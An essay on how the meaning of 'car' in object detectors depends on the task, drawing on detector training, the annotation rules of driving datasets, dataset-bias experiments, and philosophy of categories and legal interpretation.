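# What a Car Detector Means by "Car": How Learned Categories Depend on the Task They Serve

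## What does a car detector do with its sensor signals?

An object detector is a trained computer system that takes in a sensor signal, usually the pixel values of a camera image, and reports what kinds of objects are present and where they are. Some detectors use radar echoes or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu et al., 2026), the paper behind a widely deployed family of detectors, lists driving, robotics, surveillance and augmented reality among the uses of detectors. A category divides things into members and non-members, and "car" is one of the most common categories on a detector's list.

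A car detector learns from examples, not from a written definition of "car". Engineers collect images in which people have marked the cars, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its output matches the marks. Detectors serve different purposes, however. A car park operator wants to know which bays are occupied, a braking system has to avoid collisions, and an image search engine has to return the pictures its users want. It is not obvious that the same things should count as cars for all of them.

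### From pixels to a verdict

A colour image 960 pixels wide and 640 high reaches the detector as about 1.8 million numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, described a simple way to turn such numbers into a list of objects. Their system, DETR, first passes the pixels through a backbone, a neural network that condenses the image into a coarser grid. Typically each cell of the grid stands for 32 by 32 pixels and holds 2,048 numbers, so the example image becomes 30 by 20 cells. The numbers in the grid are a representation, the internal activity that the network computes from the sensor signal. A second network, a transformer, then recomputes each cell using all the others, so the surrounding road can influence how the system classifies an ambiguous patch.

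DETR next fills in a fixed number of "object queries", which *MDETR* (2021), the paper on a text-guided successor, compares to slots. For each slot, the network produces a box (centre, height and width) and a set of class scores, which are probabilities over the listed categories plus "no object". A slot might score 0.82 for "car", 0.11 for "truck" and 0.05 for "no object", with the remaining 0.02 spread over the other categories. An ordinary image has far fewer objects than there are slots, so most slots end as "no object".

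Other current detectors handle the middle of this process differently. Two-stage designs propose promising regions and then classify them. One-stage designs score every location in a single pass. Most of them then need a clean-up step to delete duplicate boxes, but Jocher and colleagues have removed that step from their latest version. The DETR line is now fast enough for live video. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) believe the detector they describe in *RF-DETR* is the first real-time one to score above 60 out of 100 on COCO, a standard benchmark. All these designs output a category name, a score and a box for each detection.

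Detectors discard every box whose score falls below a threshold. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein (2026) derive where that threshold should lie in *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection*. Suppose that boxes with a certain score are correct with probability *p*. Keeping such a box has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *F* is the loss from a false alarm. Dropping it has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, where *M* is the loss from a miss. The detector should therefore keep the box once *p* reaches *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should keep any box with at least a 10% chance of being a car. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it should require at least 90%. The values of *F* and *M* come from the application, not the image.

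In Kassem Sbeyti and Klein's example, a car fills 200 by 150 pixels at 10 metres but only 25 by 18 at 80 metres, which is smaller than one cell of DETR's grid. The detector also gives distant objects lower scores even when it classifies them correctly, so a single threshold discards good detections of them. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein therefore vary the threshold with distance.

Detections that pass the threshold go to a consumer, the part of a system (or the person) that acts on the output. The consumer may be a braking program, a database of occupied parking bays or somebody scrolling through search results.

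### How training draws the line

The behaviour of every network described so far depends on its weights, often many millions of adjustable numbers. Training is the search for weights that make the output match the labels. Carion and colleagues trained DETR on about 118,000 COCO images, in which annotators had drawn boxes around objects and given each box a category name.

For each image, the network fills its slots, and the training program pairs every labelled box with the one slot that fits it best, judged by class score and position together. It pairs the leftover slots with "no object". It then computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. A slot paired with a labelled car adds −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the slot gives to "car", plus a penalty for a misplaced box. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a probability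 of 0.1 adds about 2.3. A slot paired with "no object" adds −log of the probability it gives to "no object", but Carion and colleagues divide this by ten because there are so many such slots. The program then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes and moves on to more images.

For the same image of a delivery van, the annotators' label alone determines whether training raises or lowers the "car" score. If they marked the van as a car, a slot that gives it a "car" score of 0.1 incurs a large penalty, and training pushes the score up. If they left the van unmarked, the same slot is a leftover, and training pushes its "no object" score up and its "car" score down.

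Some influences on the boundary are unrelated to anyone's purposes. The label-assignment method common in YOLO detectors uses grid points inside each labelled box, and Jocher and colleagues point out that a very small box may contain none. The object inside then contributes nothing to training, so a detector may learn little from faraway cars even when annotators have labelled them.

### Where the task can enter

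The task is the decision or action that somebody uses the detector's output for. It can affect what counts as a car through the annotation rule, the choice of examples and counterexamples, the training objective, and the consumer of the output.

An annotation rule is a written instruction that tells human labellers what to mark. Nearmap, which applies a "car" label to aerial images, includes any four-wheeled vehicle of roughly car size but leaves out rusted or disassembled cars that no longer drive. The word "car" alone would not settle these cases. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) present a detector from Meta that accepts any short noun phrase as its category. They acknowledge that such phrases are often ambiguous, since "mirror", for instance, may or may not include the frame. They add that datasets with a fixed list of categories reduce this difficulty by defining each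 category clearly.

Even a careful rule affects the network only through the training images, so a rule against painted cars makes no difference if the images contain none. Which images are suitable depends on the task. Robinson and colleagues give the example of turning images upside down, which engineers often do to obtain more training data. A person detector for a self-driving vehicle should not train on such images, because it might then report people where there are only reflections in puddles. For sorting a photo archive, the same practice could well be harmless. The SAM 3 team trained its detector on counterexamples called "hard negatives", phrases that almost describe something in the image, and found that they improved the results.

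The training objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, and it may differ from the task. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) points out that detectors by default ignore the different consequences of missed and false detections. In DETR's loss, a missed car in the vehicle's own lane counts no more than a missed car behind a fence. Engineers can bring the objective closer to the task. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein split the loss by distance and give each part its own weight, so that engineers can prioritise, for example, detecting obstacles beyond 50 metres by adjusting a weight. The objective can also drift towards something no user asked for. Robinson and colleagues found that recent detectors fit the COCO benchmark in ways that worsen their performance on other data.

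The program that uses the detector's output can affect what counts as a car after training has finished. It sets the detection threshold and may combine the detections with other information. A braking program can treat every "car" box as a solid object, while a program that predicts traffic can add measured speeds and ignore parked cars. With SAM 3, the user can also shift the category's boundary during use by supplying positive or negative example boxes.

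The task may not always influence the detector at these points, and its influence may be small when it does. RF-DETR starts from DINOv2, a backbone already trained on a very large collection of images, and its developers only then adapt it to a particular dataset. If such a backbone already separates cars from everything else, the annotation rule may do little more than name a category the network had learned without it.

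### Having a meaning and having this meaning

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols in a computer could have any meaning of their own. He imagined a person trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, never to a horse or a stone. Harnad thought that a program that manipulates symbols only by their shape is in the same position. We can interpret its symbols, but their meaning is then "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He took this worry partly from the philosopher John Searle, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Searle's criticism also covered neural networks, while Harnad's covered only symbolic AI.

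Harnad's proposed remedy closely resembles a detector. He distinguished iconic representations, which are analogue copies of sensory input, from categorical representations, which keep only the features that separate members of a category from things they might be confused with. Iconic representations are enough to judge whether two horses look alike, but calling something a horse requires a categorical one. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn categorical representations from examples paired with names. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded this way, a system can combine them to form "zebra".

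He would not have credited a car detector with meaning on these grounds alone. In his view, names that a system reliably attaches to objects are only "an inert taxonomy" until the system can combine them into statements. He also considered grounding a problem for models of the mind but not for AI in general, because a useful machine may not need symbols with intrinsic meaning.

We can leave aside whether the detector's "car" means anything in this demanding sense. The detector has the causal link that the dictionary lacks: cars reflect light, the camera turns the light into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into an output. But this link doesn't settle which category the network detects. It could be cars, vehicles in working order, or surfaces with a certain look. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) similarly asked what an agent's symbols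 are grounded as, and in what contexts, instead of whether they are well grounded. If an agent has only ever met white rabbits, its word for them may mean "rabbit" or "white rabbit", and its behaviour so far would be the same.

In *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?*, Harnad argued that a learner acquires "edible mushroom" by contrast with the local things it might mistake for one, which may differ between suburban Tbilisi and suburban Atlanta. Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, added that the same newborn chicks can be sorted by sex or by species, and that only corrective feedback shows the learner which sorting is wanted. But he allowed that in a world containing only boomerangs and people shaped like the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a learner could tell them apart through exposure alone. Learning to detect cars might require feedback, as with the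 chicks, or only exposure, as with the boomerangs.

### Six objects and three tasks

Suppose a detector's camera passes six objects, and three systems that use the detector's output need different information about them. A braking system needs to identify whether an object is a solid obstacle. A traffic predictor needs to estimate whether it could move off under its own control. An image search engine needs to determine whether to return the picture when somebody types "car".

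| Object | Is it a solid obstacle? | Could it move off under its own control? | Should a picture search for "car" return it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) a moving sedan | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) a sedan in a parking bay | yes | yes | yes |
| (c) a sedan towed backwards | yes | no | yes |
| (d) a life-size picture of a sedan painted on the road | no | no | yes |
| (e) a burnt-out car shell at the roadside | yes | no | yes |
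| (f) a moving delivery van | yes | yes | no |

Only the two ordinary sedans, (a) and (b), receive a yes in every column, and they are the only objects for which the traffic predictor and the search engine give the same answer. The braking system and the search engine give different answers for the painted sedan, which is harmless to drive over but is still a picture of a car, and for the van, which is dangerous to hit but does not match what the searcher typed.

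The answers are stipulated, and some are debatable. A searcher might accept vans, for example, but the three columns would still differ. Choices made before and during training would also affect how a real detector handles these cases. Nearmap's rule would exclude the burnt-out shell (e), as the traffic predictor requires, but the braking system must detect it. To distinguish the painted sedan (d) from a real car, a detector would need counterexamples in training, since the painted sedan was designed to look like one.

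The table can be read as showing three categories that share a name, each with a boundary set by its task. On this reading, an order for "a car detector" is incomplete until the customer says what it is for. The table can also be read as showing a single category, "car", with tasks that differ only in what other information they require: whether the thing is solid, whether it can drive, and whether it is an object or a picture of one. An engineer who takes this view would build one detector and leave each consumer to add the rest. Both readings fit all eighteen answers, so the table doesn't settle which is right. It leaves open how far the task fixes the boundary of a learned category, how far the world or the learning process fixes it independently, and whether anyone could specify "car" without saying what the detector is for.

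## Do datasets and people agree on what counts as a car?

The answers in the six-object table were stipulated, but published annotation rules show what real organisations count as a car, and some state what the labels are for. Most of the detailed rules come from driving research, where companies and universities release datasets of recordings in which people have marked the objects. Even within this field, *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) points to ambiguities and inconsistencies that limit agreement on classes between datasets.

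### Seven rules for one word

Seven datasets cover much of the variety. Nearmap labels aerial photographs. The other six come from sensors on vehicles or at the roadside. KITTI, first released in 2012, covers a German city and the countryside around it. The robotaxi company nuTonomy recorded nuScenes in Boston and Singapore (Fong, Liong and colleagues, *nuScenes Revisited*, 2025). Waymo, another robotaxi company, has released recordings from several American cities. *ROAD* (2021) labels what road users are doing as well as what they are, *BadODD* (2024) covers roads in Bangladesh, and *Mixed Signals* (2025) combines lidar from three vehicles and a roadside unit.

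| Dataset | What makes something a car | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nearmap | four wheels, roughly car-sized, room for about six people | leaves out campervans and cars that no longer drive |
| *Mixed Signals* | designed primarily to carry passengers | pickups are trucks, police cars are emergency vehicles |
| nuScenes | designed primarily for personal use | pickups are trucks, vans for personal use are cars |
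| *ROAD* | no larger than a multi-purpose vehicle | vans are "medium vehicles" |
| *BadODD* | four wheels, medium size, runs on diesel, gas or another fossil fuel | anything with a siren is a "priority vehicle" |
| KITTI | a "car" label, separate from "van" | vans count neither for nor against a detector |
| Waymo | no separate category for cars | cars, trucks and buses are all vehicles |

Every definition covers an ordinary petrol sedan, although Waymo's annotators label it only as a vehicle. For other vehicles, the datasets use different kinds of criteria. Nearmap and ROAD classify mainly by size. Mixed Signals and nuScenes classify by design, so a pickup and an SUV of the same length fall into different categories. BadODD's definition also depends on the source of power. Nearmap also excludes wrecks, a rule based on the vehicle's current condition rather than its size or design.

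A rule based on what a vehicle is designed for concerns the vehicle's purpose, not the detector's. Under the nuScenes instructions, a family's SUV is a car whether the detector is used for a robotaxi or a traffic survey. Defining cars by function is therefore not by itself evidence that the detector's task has shaped the category.

### Purposes and accidents

Nearmap's rule fits its use well. The company suggests using cars on asphalt to locate parking lots, and a rusting wreck in a yard is poor evidence of one. It advises caution in counting cars, because they move and an aerial survey may take place at an unrepresentative hour. For crowded lots, it recommends estimating the number of cars from their total area, since tightly packed vehicles are hard to tell apart. A "car" label that merges neighbouring vehicles is still useful for finding parking lots, though a braking system could not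 use it.

How datasets label emergency vehicles also reflects what the labels are for. Mixed Signals gives these vehicles their own category because they are important in urban traffic, and ROAD also separates them from cars. BadODD's "priority vehicle" can be any size and run on fuel or pedals, as long as it has a siren on top. A fire engine and a pedal-driven ambulance have little in common physically, but other drivers have to make way for both.

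Some category boundaries also depend on the sensors. *SemanticKITTI* (2019) adds labels to KITTI's lidar recordings, and its "bicyclist" label includes people standing within arm's reach of a bicycle. A single lidar scan has too few points to separate a rider from the bicycle, so the annotators had no use for a finer distinction. The nuScenes developers discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points. Fong and colleagues point out that this is unfair to camera-only detectors, because some of the remaining boxes surround objects that the camera could not see.

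Other differences have little to do with what anyone needs. The supplement to *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset, lists 23 categories, including separate ones for ambulances and police vehicles. For the detection contest, the developers merged similar categories and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten categories and none for ambulances or police vehicles. If a training program omits their boxes, a police car becomes background, just as an unlabeled delivery van does. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) counts emergency vehicles as cars to simplify classification in its experiments on nuImages, a companion collection with the same taxonomy. A police car is therefore a car in those experiments but has no category in the contest, and neither decision was based on how a vehicle should behave around the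 police.

BadODD defines vehicle classes by wheels, power and size to avoid adding a class for each new kind of vehicle. Its definitions allow for electric autorickshaws, trucks and motorbikes, but the entry for "car" lists only fossil fuels. Read literally, this excludes a battery-powered hatchback, which is presumably an oversight.

The Mixed Signals dataset defines its categories in two documents that don't quite match. The published definitions put pickups under "truck". The instructions to annotators list "all personal/recreational vehicles" under "car" and leave the description of "truck" blank, so an annotator could reasonably have marked a private pickup as a car. Mopeds are motorcycles in one document and portable mobility vehicles in the other. The instructions also give two conflicting rules for objects an annotator can't identify, which are to leave them unlabeled and to label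 them "unsure". They say that speed bumps and raised crosswalks are not cars, which makes sense only for people looking at clouds of laser points. Much of this doesn't affect the dataset's main benchmark, because its detectors distinguish only vehicles, bikes and pedestrians.

Written rules also leave out part of the labelling process. Scale AI, the company that labelled nuScenes, carried out several rounds of quality control that Fong and colleagues call undocumented. nuTonomy's team then checked the class and size of every tracked object. Their decisions about hard cases became part of the category, whether or not anyone added them to the instructions.

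### Vans, trucks and the Waymo vehicle

KITTI labels vans separately from cars, but its scoring program does not count them for or against a car detector. *KITTI Car Detection Evaluation in the World Space* (prclibo, 2016) includes an adapted copy of the program that shows how this works. If a detector reports a van as a car, the program records neither a success nor a false alarm, and if the detector does not report the van, the program does not record a miss. A "car" box around a truck, however, counts as a false alarm.

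Waymo avoids the question of what counts as a car by labelling vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A single vehicle class is plausible for collision avoidance, since a robotaxi must avoid trucks as well as cars. But the class causes problems when other people reuse the labels. *AD-PT* (2023) lists KITTI's classes as "car, pedestrian, cyclist" and Waymo's as "vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist". An engineer who matched these lists by position would train a detector to label buses as cars.

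Researchers have split Waymo's vehicle class when they needed narrower ones. In 2023, Oxford Brookes University added types such as "large vehicle" to the same recordings, and Waymo now lists that release on its download page. *MDT3D* (2023), which trains one detector on several datasets, split the class by size instead of adding human labels. It plotted the volumes of Waymo's vehicle boxes, found three common ranges, and used them to define small, medium and large vehicles. It then assigned all the other datasets' cars to "small vehicle". The three ranges were already present in Waymo's measurements, but the researchers looked for them because they needed to combine datasets.

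### What a detector loses when it moves

If datasets differ in what they count as a car, a detector trained on one should do badly on another. Torralba and Efros (2011) found this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, in an experiment that predates the neural networks now in use. They trained image classifiers on six collections of photographs, using 500 images with cars and 2,000 without for each classifier. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images with cars above the rest. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on the collections they were trained on and 27.5% on the other five. The loss varied widely. The classifier trained on PASCAL lost 7% of its score when tested on the other collections, while the one trained on Caltech-101 lost 73%.

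Torralba and Efros also cut out the cars from five collections and trained a program to guess which collection each car came from. It was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance, because the cars themselves differed between collections. Caltech-101 showed cars mostly from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view of cars in LabelMe.

"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" proposes four possible sources of bias. Selection bias arises when collectors prefer certain kinds of image, such as street scenes. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as always photographing cars from the same angle. Category bias arises when labellers disagree about what a word covers, as they might with "painting" and "picture". Negative set bias arises when the images without cars don't represent the rest of the world well. Only category bias is a disagreement about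 definitions, and the experiment does not show how much of the drop in performance across datasets it caused.

Even when every annotator follows the same rule, the choice of negative examples can shift the boundary a detector learns. Torralba and Efros tested each detector against non-cars pooled from all six collections instead of only those from its own collection. Performance fell by about 20% for detectors trained on three of the collections, probably because they mistook unfamiliar objects for cars. Harnad's mushroom picker would have the same difficulty after moving from Tbilisi to Atlanta. Torralba and Efros also remarked that it makes little sense to speak of an unbiased picture of the visual world without specifying the observer and the task. They could compare the collections because they assumed that all six served roughly the same task, detecting common objects in the places people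 usually encounter.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, came closer to separating differences between the cars from differences between the definitions. They trained lidar detectors on five driving datasets and tested each detector on all five. The detectors draw a three-dimensional box around each car. A box counts as correct only if the volume it shares with the annotators' box is more than 70% of the volume the two boxes cover together. On nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo's recordings, a detector trained on Waymo had an average precision of 85.3, while one trained on KITTI had 11.9.

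The KITTI detector's low score on Waymo came mostly from the size of its boxes rather than from having learned a different category. Wang and colleagues ran detectors trained on the other datasets on KITTI and relaxed the overlap requirement. Once the requirement fell below 40%, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, because they were finding the same cars but drawing boxes of the wrong size. When the researchers gave the KITTI detector's boxes on Waymo their true dimensions, without changing position or orientation, its score rose from 11.9 to 77.1, closing nearly nine-tenths of the gap.

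The reason is that lidar reaches only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars it was trained on. The average car in KITTI is 3.89 metres long, and the average "car" in Waymo is 4.80 metres. Such averages are easy to obtain even when the dimensions of each car are unknown, so Wang and colleagues resized the cars in KITTI's training scenes, including their laser points, by the average difference in car size between the two datasets. They then trained the detector a little further. Its score on Waymo rose to 53.3, recovering more than half of the loss. Training on just ten labelled Waymo scenes, without the resizing, raised it to 70.9.

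These results suggest that the gap comes more from differences in the cars than from differences in how the datasets define "car", but these causes are not fully separate. Waymo's average includes trucks and buses, because Waymo has no narrower class. nuScenes labels trucks separately and still has an average car length of 4.64 metres, so most of the difference from KITTI remains. That comparison is also imperfect, because nuScenes counts some vans as cars and KITTI labels them separately. Wang and colleagues also looked at sales data, which don't depend on annotators' labels. The average length was 4.40 metres in Germany and 5.15 metres in the United States, though pickups probably raise the American figure.

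Differences in how datasets define a car also had some effect. Wang and colleagues note that a detector trained on Waymo tends to classify trucks as cars, which produces more false alarms on other datasets. Argoverse, another American dataset, labels the Ford F-Series pickup as a car, while nuScenes labels some of these pickups as trucks. The researchers expect such mismatches to reduce accuracy even between datasets from similar places with similar sensors, but they do not measure this effect separately.

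### Several people, one image

A fixed list of categories with one official definition each can hide disagreement among the people who apply it. SAM 3 accepts any short phrase, so its developers could not write a rule for each category. For their most carefully checked test set, three people independently marked each pair of image and phrase. The scorer compares SAM 3's output with all three answers and uses the best match, so more than one reading of a phrase can be correct. SAM 3 scored about 54 out of 100 on a measure that combines recognising objects with outlining them, while the team estimated human performance at about 73.

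The human score falls short of 100 partly because people read phrases differently. Overlooked objects and careless outlines also lower it, so it does not directly measure disagreement over categories. Some disagreement is about what is visible, and a person who overlooks a distant car may have the same idea of a car as the annotator who marked it. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* notes that people failed to recognise about 2% of the marked boxes at its hardest level.

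### Official cars

Governments and insurers also classify vehicles, and their definitions reflect their purposes more openly than the datasets' definitions do. The US federal regulations for fuel-economy labels, published online in the eCFR, classify cars by interior volume. A midsize car, for example, has at least 110 but less than 120 cubic feet. The same regulations group minivans with pickups as light trucks. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *HLDI automobile size and class definitions* (2020), used for American insurance statistics, classifies minivans as passenger cars. The institute acknowledges that minivans have the physical characteristics of vans, but says they are designed for consumers' transport needs, typically those of a family.

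Manitoba Public Insurance's *Passenger vehicle body styles* defines buses partly by their use. A bus normally has the principal purpose of carrying 11 or more people, but a passenger van used to carry disabled people is a bus however few seats it has. Two identical vans can therefore belong to different categories, and camera images could not be used to distinguish them without additional clues about their use.

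When a category has consequences, it can also change the things being classified. The Autopian, a motoring publication, explains that cars face stricter US fuel-economy and emissions standards than trucks, so a manufacturer benefits if small changes move a model into the truck class. It also observes that the official definition does not always match our intuitions about what counts as a car or a truck. That complaint makes sense only if readers already have an idea of "car" that the regulation fails to capture. Official definitions vary with the purpose they were written for.

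### How tree experts sort trees

*Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts* (Medin, Lynch and colleagues, 1997) gives better evidence about whether people's purposes shape their own concepts. The study compared taxonomists, landscape workers and parks maintenance workers, who all knew trees well but used their knowledge differently. The researchers asked them to sort the names of tree species into groups and then judge how properties such as a disease would be shared among the trees.

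The taxonomists and the maintenance workers both sorted trees largely by form, though they weighted features differently. The landscapers sorted by use, for example by whether a tree suited a particular kind of planting. The taxonomists' and maintenance workers' groups predicted how they reasoned about shared properties, but the landscapers' groups did not predict how the landscapers reasoned. If purpose completely determined a person's concept of a tree, the landscapers should have reasoned with their groups too. Instead, they seem to have had a practical way of arranging trees and a separate understanding of which trees were alike.

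Medin and colleagues also found that the genus level, roughly "oak" or "maple", was privileged across the groups. This supports the idea of a shared core that different purposes then subdivide or rearrange. It is less clear how far this idea applies to cars. Species in a genus tend to share many hidden properties, such as susceptibility to disease, because they have common ancestry. A sedan and a pickup may share an engine, but that is because a manufacturer chose to use it in both.

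### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about nearly the same boundary since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. He thought the rule plainly covers a motor car, but he was less sure about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which somebody has to decide on grounds other than the word's meaning. KITTI's scorer treats vans as this kind of case and counts a van detected as a car as neither correct nor an error.

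Lon Fuller replied the same year in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. Fuller argued more broadly that even the easy cases are easy only because we already understand what the rule is for. In his view, a car seems obviously forbidden because we can picture the noise and danger that the rule is meant to prevent.

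Fuller's example combines two questions: whether the memorial is a vehicle and whether the rule applies to it. A visitor could call the memorial a truck, and therefore a vehicle, and still hold that the rule doesn't apply. On this view, the category stays fixed and the purpose limits only what people do with it. Similarly, an engineer could say that the burnt-out shell in the six-object table is a car but that the traffic predictor should ignore it. Fuller would answer that nobody can settle what "vehicle" means in a rule without considering the rule's aim.

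Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked more than 2,000 people, including judges and law students, to classify objects under terms such as "vehicle". Some relied on their own understanding, some on a dictionary definition, and some on examples of how people use the word. Those who used the dictionary tended to apply a broader category, and those who used examples a narrower one centred on typical members. The boundary moved with the source of guidance, even though the purpose of the rule stayed the same. Annotators who work from a written definition may likewise draw a different line from those who work from sample pictures.

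In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and colleagues (2020) tested how a rule's wording and purpose affect people's judgements of whether someone has violated it. Their cases included acts that broke the wording but didn't defeat the purpose, and acts that did the reverse. Both wording and purpose affected judgements, but wording had the larger effect. Purpose had more influence under conditions that encouraged quick, spontaneous answers, and wording had more under conditions that encouraged analysis. These results don't fully support either philosopher, because people do consider purpose, as Fuller said, but the wording constrains them even when the purpose supports a different judgement.

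In a larger set of studies with 5,794 participants, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) found the same general preference for wording, although its strength varied markedly across 15 countries. Legal experts relied on the wording more than other people did. Their paper, *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*, offers the need to coordinate as an explanation. In a two-player game, participants who had to reach the same answer without communicating relied more on literal meaning. Similarly, annotators rarely discuss individual images with one another, and a project needs their answers to match, so they have a reason to keep to the common reading of "car" even where the detector's purpose would suggest another.

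### How large is the edge?

Label counts give a rough idea of how many vehicles are in dispute. In the training data that *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* describes, about 82% of the boxes around cars, trucks, buses, construction vehicles and trailers are labeled "car". Widening "car" to include all of them, roughly as Waymo does, would change the label on fewer than one in five of these boxes. The figure depends on the place, though. Wang and colleagues report that the best-selling "car" in the United States is the Ford F-Series, a pickup that Argoverse and nuScenes classify differently.

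An ordinary working sedan is a car under nearly every rule and for nearly every purpose considered here. Vans, pickups, police cars and wrecks change category when the purpose changes or when somebody writes the rule carelessly. This is good evidence that the category has a shared core, but weaker evidence that the core doesn't depend on purpose. Six of the seven datasets serve research on road traffic, and their developers may agree about sedans because they all want detectors to do much the same thing. Nearmap's aerial labels and the insurers' tables come from outside that field and still include sedans, which makes a common purpose a less likely explanation.

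## Could sensor data alone settle the category?

If rules written for very different purposes all count an ordinary sedan as a car, perhaps the category doesn't need a rule. Cars may be so alike that a system comparing enough sensor signals would group them together without being told what the category is for.

### Two views of one car

The most direct way to compare two images is to subtract one from the other pixel by pixel and add up the differences. Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, used such sums to calculate the index (*O* − *V*) / (*O* + *V*), where *O* is the average difference between two objects seen from the same angle and *V* is the average difference between two views of the same object. A wine glass and a sphere score 1 because neither looks different when it turns. Two objects score close to −1 when they resemble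 each other and their outlines shorten a lot as they turn.

A sedan and a van are both long and look fairly similar, so their index may well be below zero. Suppose the two vehicles differ by 30 units when seen from the same angle, while the side and front views of either vehicle differ by 50. The index is then (30 − 50) / (30 + 50), or −0.25. A program that sorted these four images by their pixels would group the two side views together and the two front views together.

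*Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (2025) measured distances between images of a single car model as it turned. The distance between two images depended mostly on the angle between the car's poses, but it fell again at half a turn because a car looks much the same from opposite directions.

Labels don't necessarily solve this problem. *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) tested a simple model that detects edges at various orientations and scales, roughly as the first stage of the visual cortex does. Trained on 15 labelled photographs per category, the model identified 61% of the images in Caltech-101, matching or beating the leading systems of the time. But on computer-generated images of just two categories, cars and planes, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the objects varied in position, size and pose. At one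 level of variation, increasing the training images from 100 to 1,530 per category added only 2.7 percentage points.

Brains do better with the same kind of signal. Ratan Murty and Arun recorded 111 neurons in a late stage of the visual system of two monkeys that had not been trained on the objects they were shown. At first the neurons responded mainly to the view, in a way that pixel differences could explain, but shortly afterwards they responded mainly to which object it was. Images therefore contain the information needed to recognise a car from a new angle, but a system has to compare something other than raw pixels to use it.

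### Sixty-four ways to sort six objects

A program could instead compare meaningful properties and call two things similar if they share many. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that this fails if every property counts equally, because an ugly duckling and a swan are then as similar as two swans. He named the result the theorem of the ugly duckling.

The theorem applies to the six objects that the detector's camera passed, from the moving sedan to the delivery van. Each object is either inside or outside a given category, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible categories, from the empty one to the one that contains all six.

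A category that contains both the moving sedan and the van can include or exclude each of the other four objects, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such categories. By the same reasoning, 16 categories contain neither, 16 contain only the sedan and 16 contain only the van, which means 32 categories separate the two. These counts don't depend on any facts about sedans or vans, so they are the same for every pair of objects.

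| Pair | Same answer to how many of the three task questions? | Categories that contain both | Categories that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving sedan, parked sedan | 3 | 16 | 32 |
| moving sedan, van | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| moving sedan, painted sedan | 1 | 16 | 32 |
| painted sedan, van | 0 | 16 | 32 |

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson expresses the result as a proportion. Of the 48 categories that contain at least one member of a pair, 16 contain both, so the degree of resemblance is always one-third.

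The theorem doesn't depend on arbitrary lists, although many of the 64 categories look artificial, such as the one that contains only the painted sedan and the van. The three task questions (is it solid, could it move off, should a search return it) produce four different patterns of answers among the six objects. Combining the questions with "and", "or" and "not" defines 2⁴ = 16 categories, including "solid but not what the searcher wants". For any two objects with different patterns, 4 of these categories contain both and 8 contain only one. The sedan agrees with the van on more of the original questions than it does with the painted sedan, but this difference disappears once the combinations count too.

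### Do all categories count equally?

The obvious premise to reject is that all 64 categories are equally important, since nobody sorts the world that way. Blumson shows that removing some categories may not help. If we remove those with no members, only the empty one goes, and each pair still shares 16. If we keep only the six with a single member, no pair shares any, and everything is equally dissimilar. He prefers to keep all the categories but weight them differently. Philosophers disagree about what the weights are. Nelson Goodman regarded them as a matter of importance to somebody, while David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others.

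Taking the weights from a task is easy but circular, because the resulting similarities only reflect what whoever chose the weights already wanted to know. If a braking engineer gives all the weight to solidity, the five solid objects become alike and the painted sedan stands apart, whereas the van stands apart if a search company gives all the weight to its own question.

Simplicity might provide a way to weight categories without reference to a task. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) gives each program that generates a category the weight *e*^(−β*L*), where *L* is the program's length and β controls how much length matters. With β = ln 2, a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program. Two objects are similar if the categories that contain both have a large share of the weight. As β approaches zero, length stops mattering and the ugly duckling result essentially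 returns.

But program length depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in test for solidity makes the braking system's category very short to write down. The choice of language matters less as descriptions get longer, but it could easily determine how six objects are sorted. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a more general theorem that also covers an example of this difficulty, Goodman's invented colour "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. We find "green" simpler than "grue", but a speaker who had grown up with "grue" might not.

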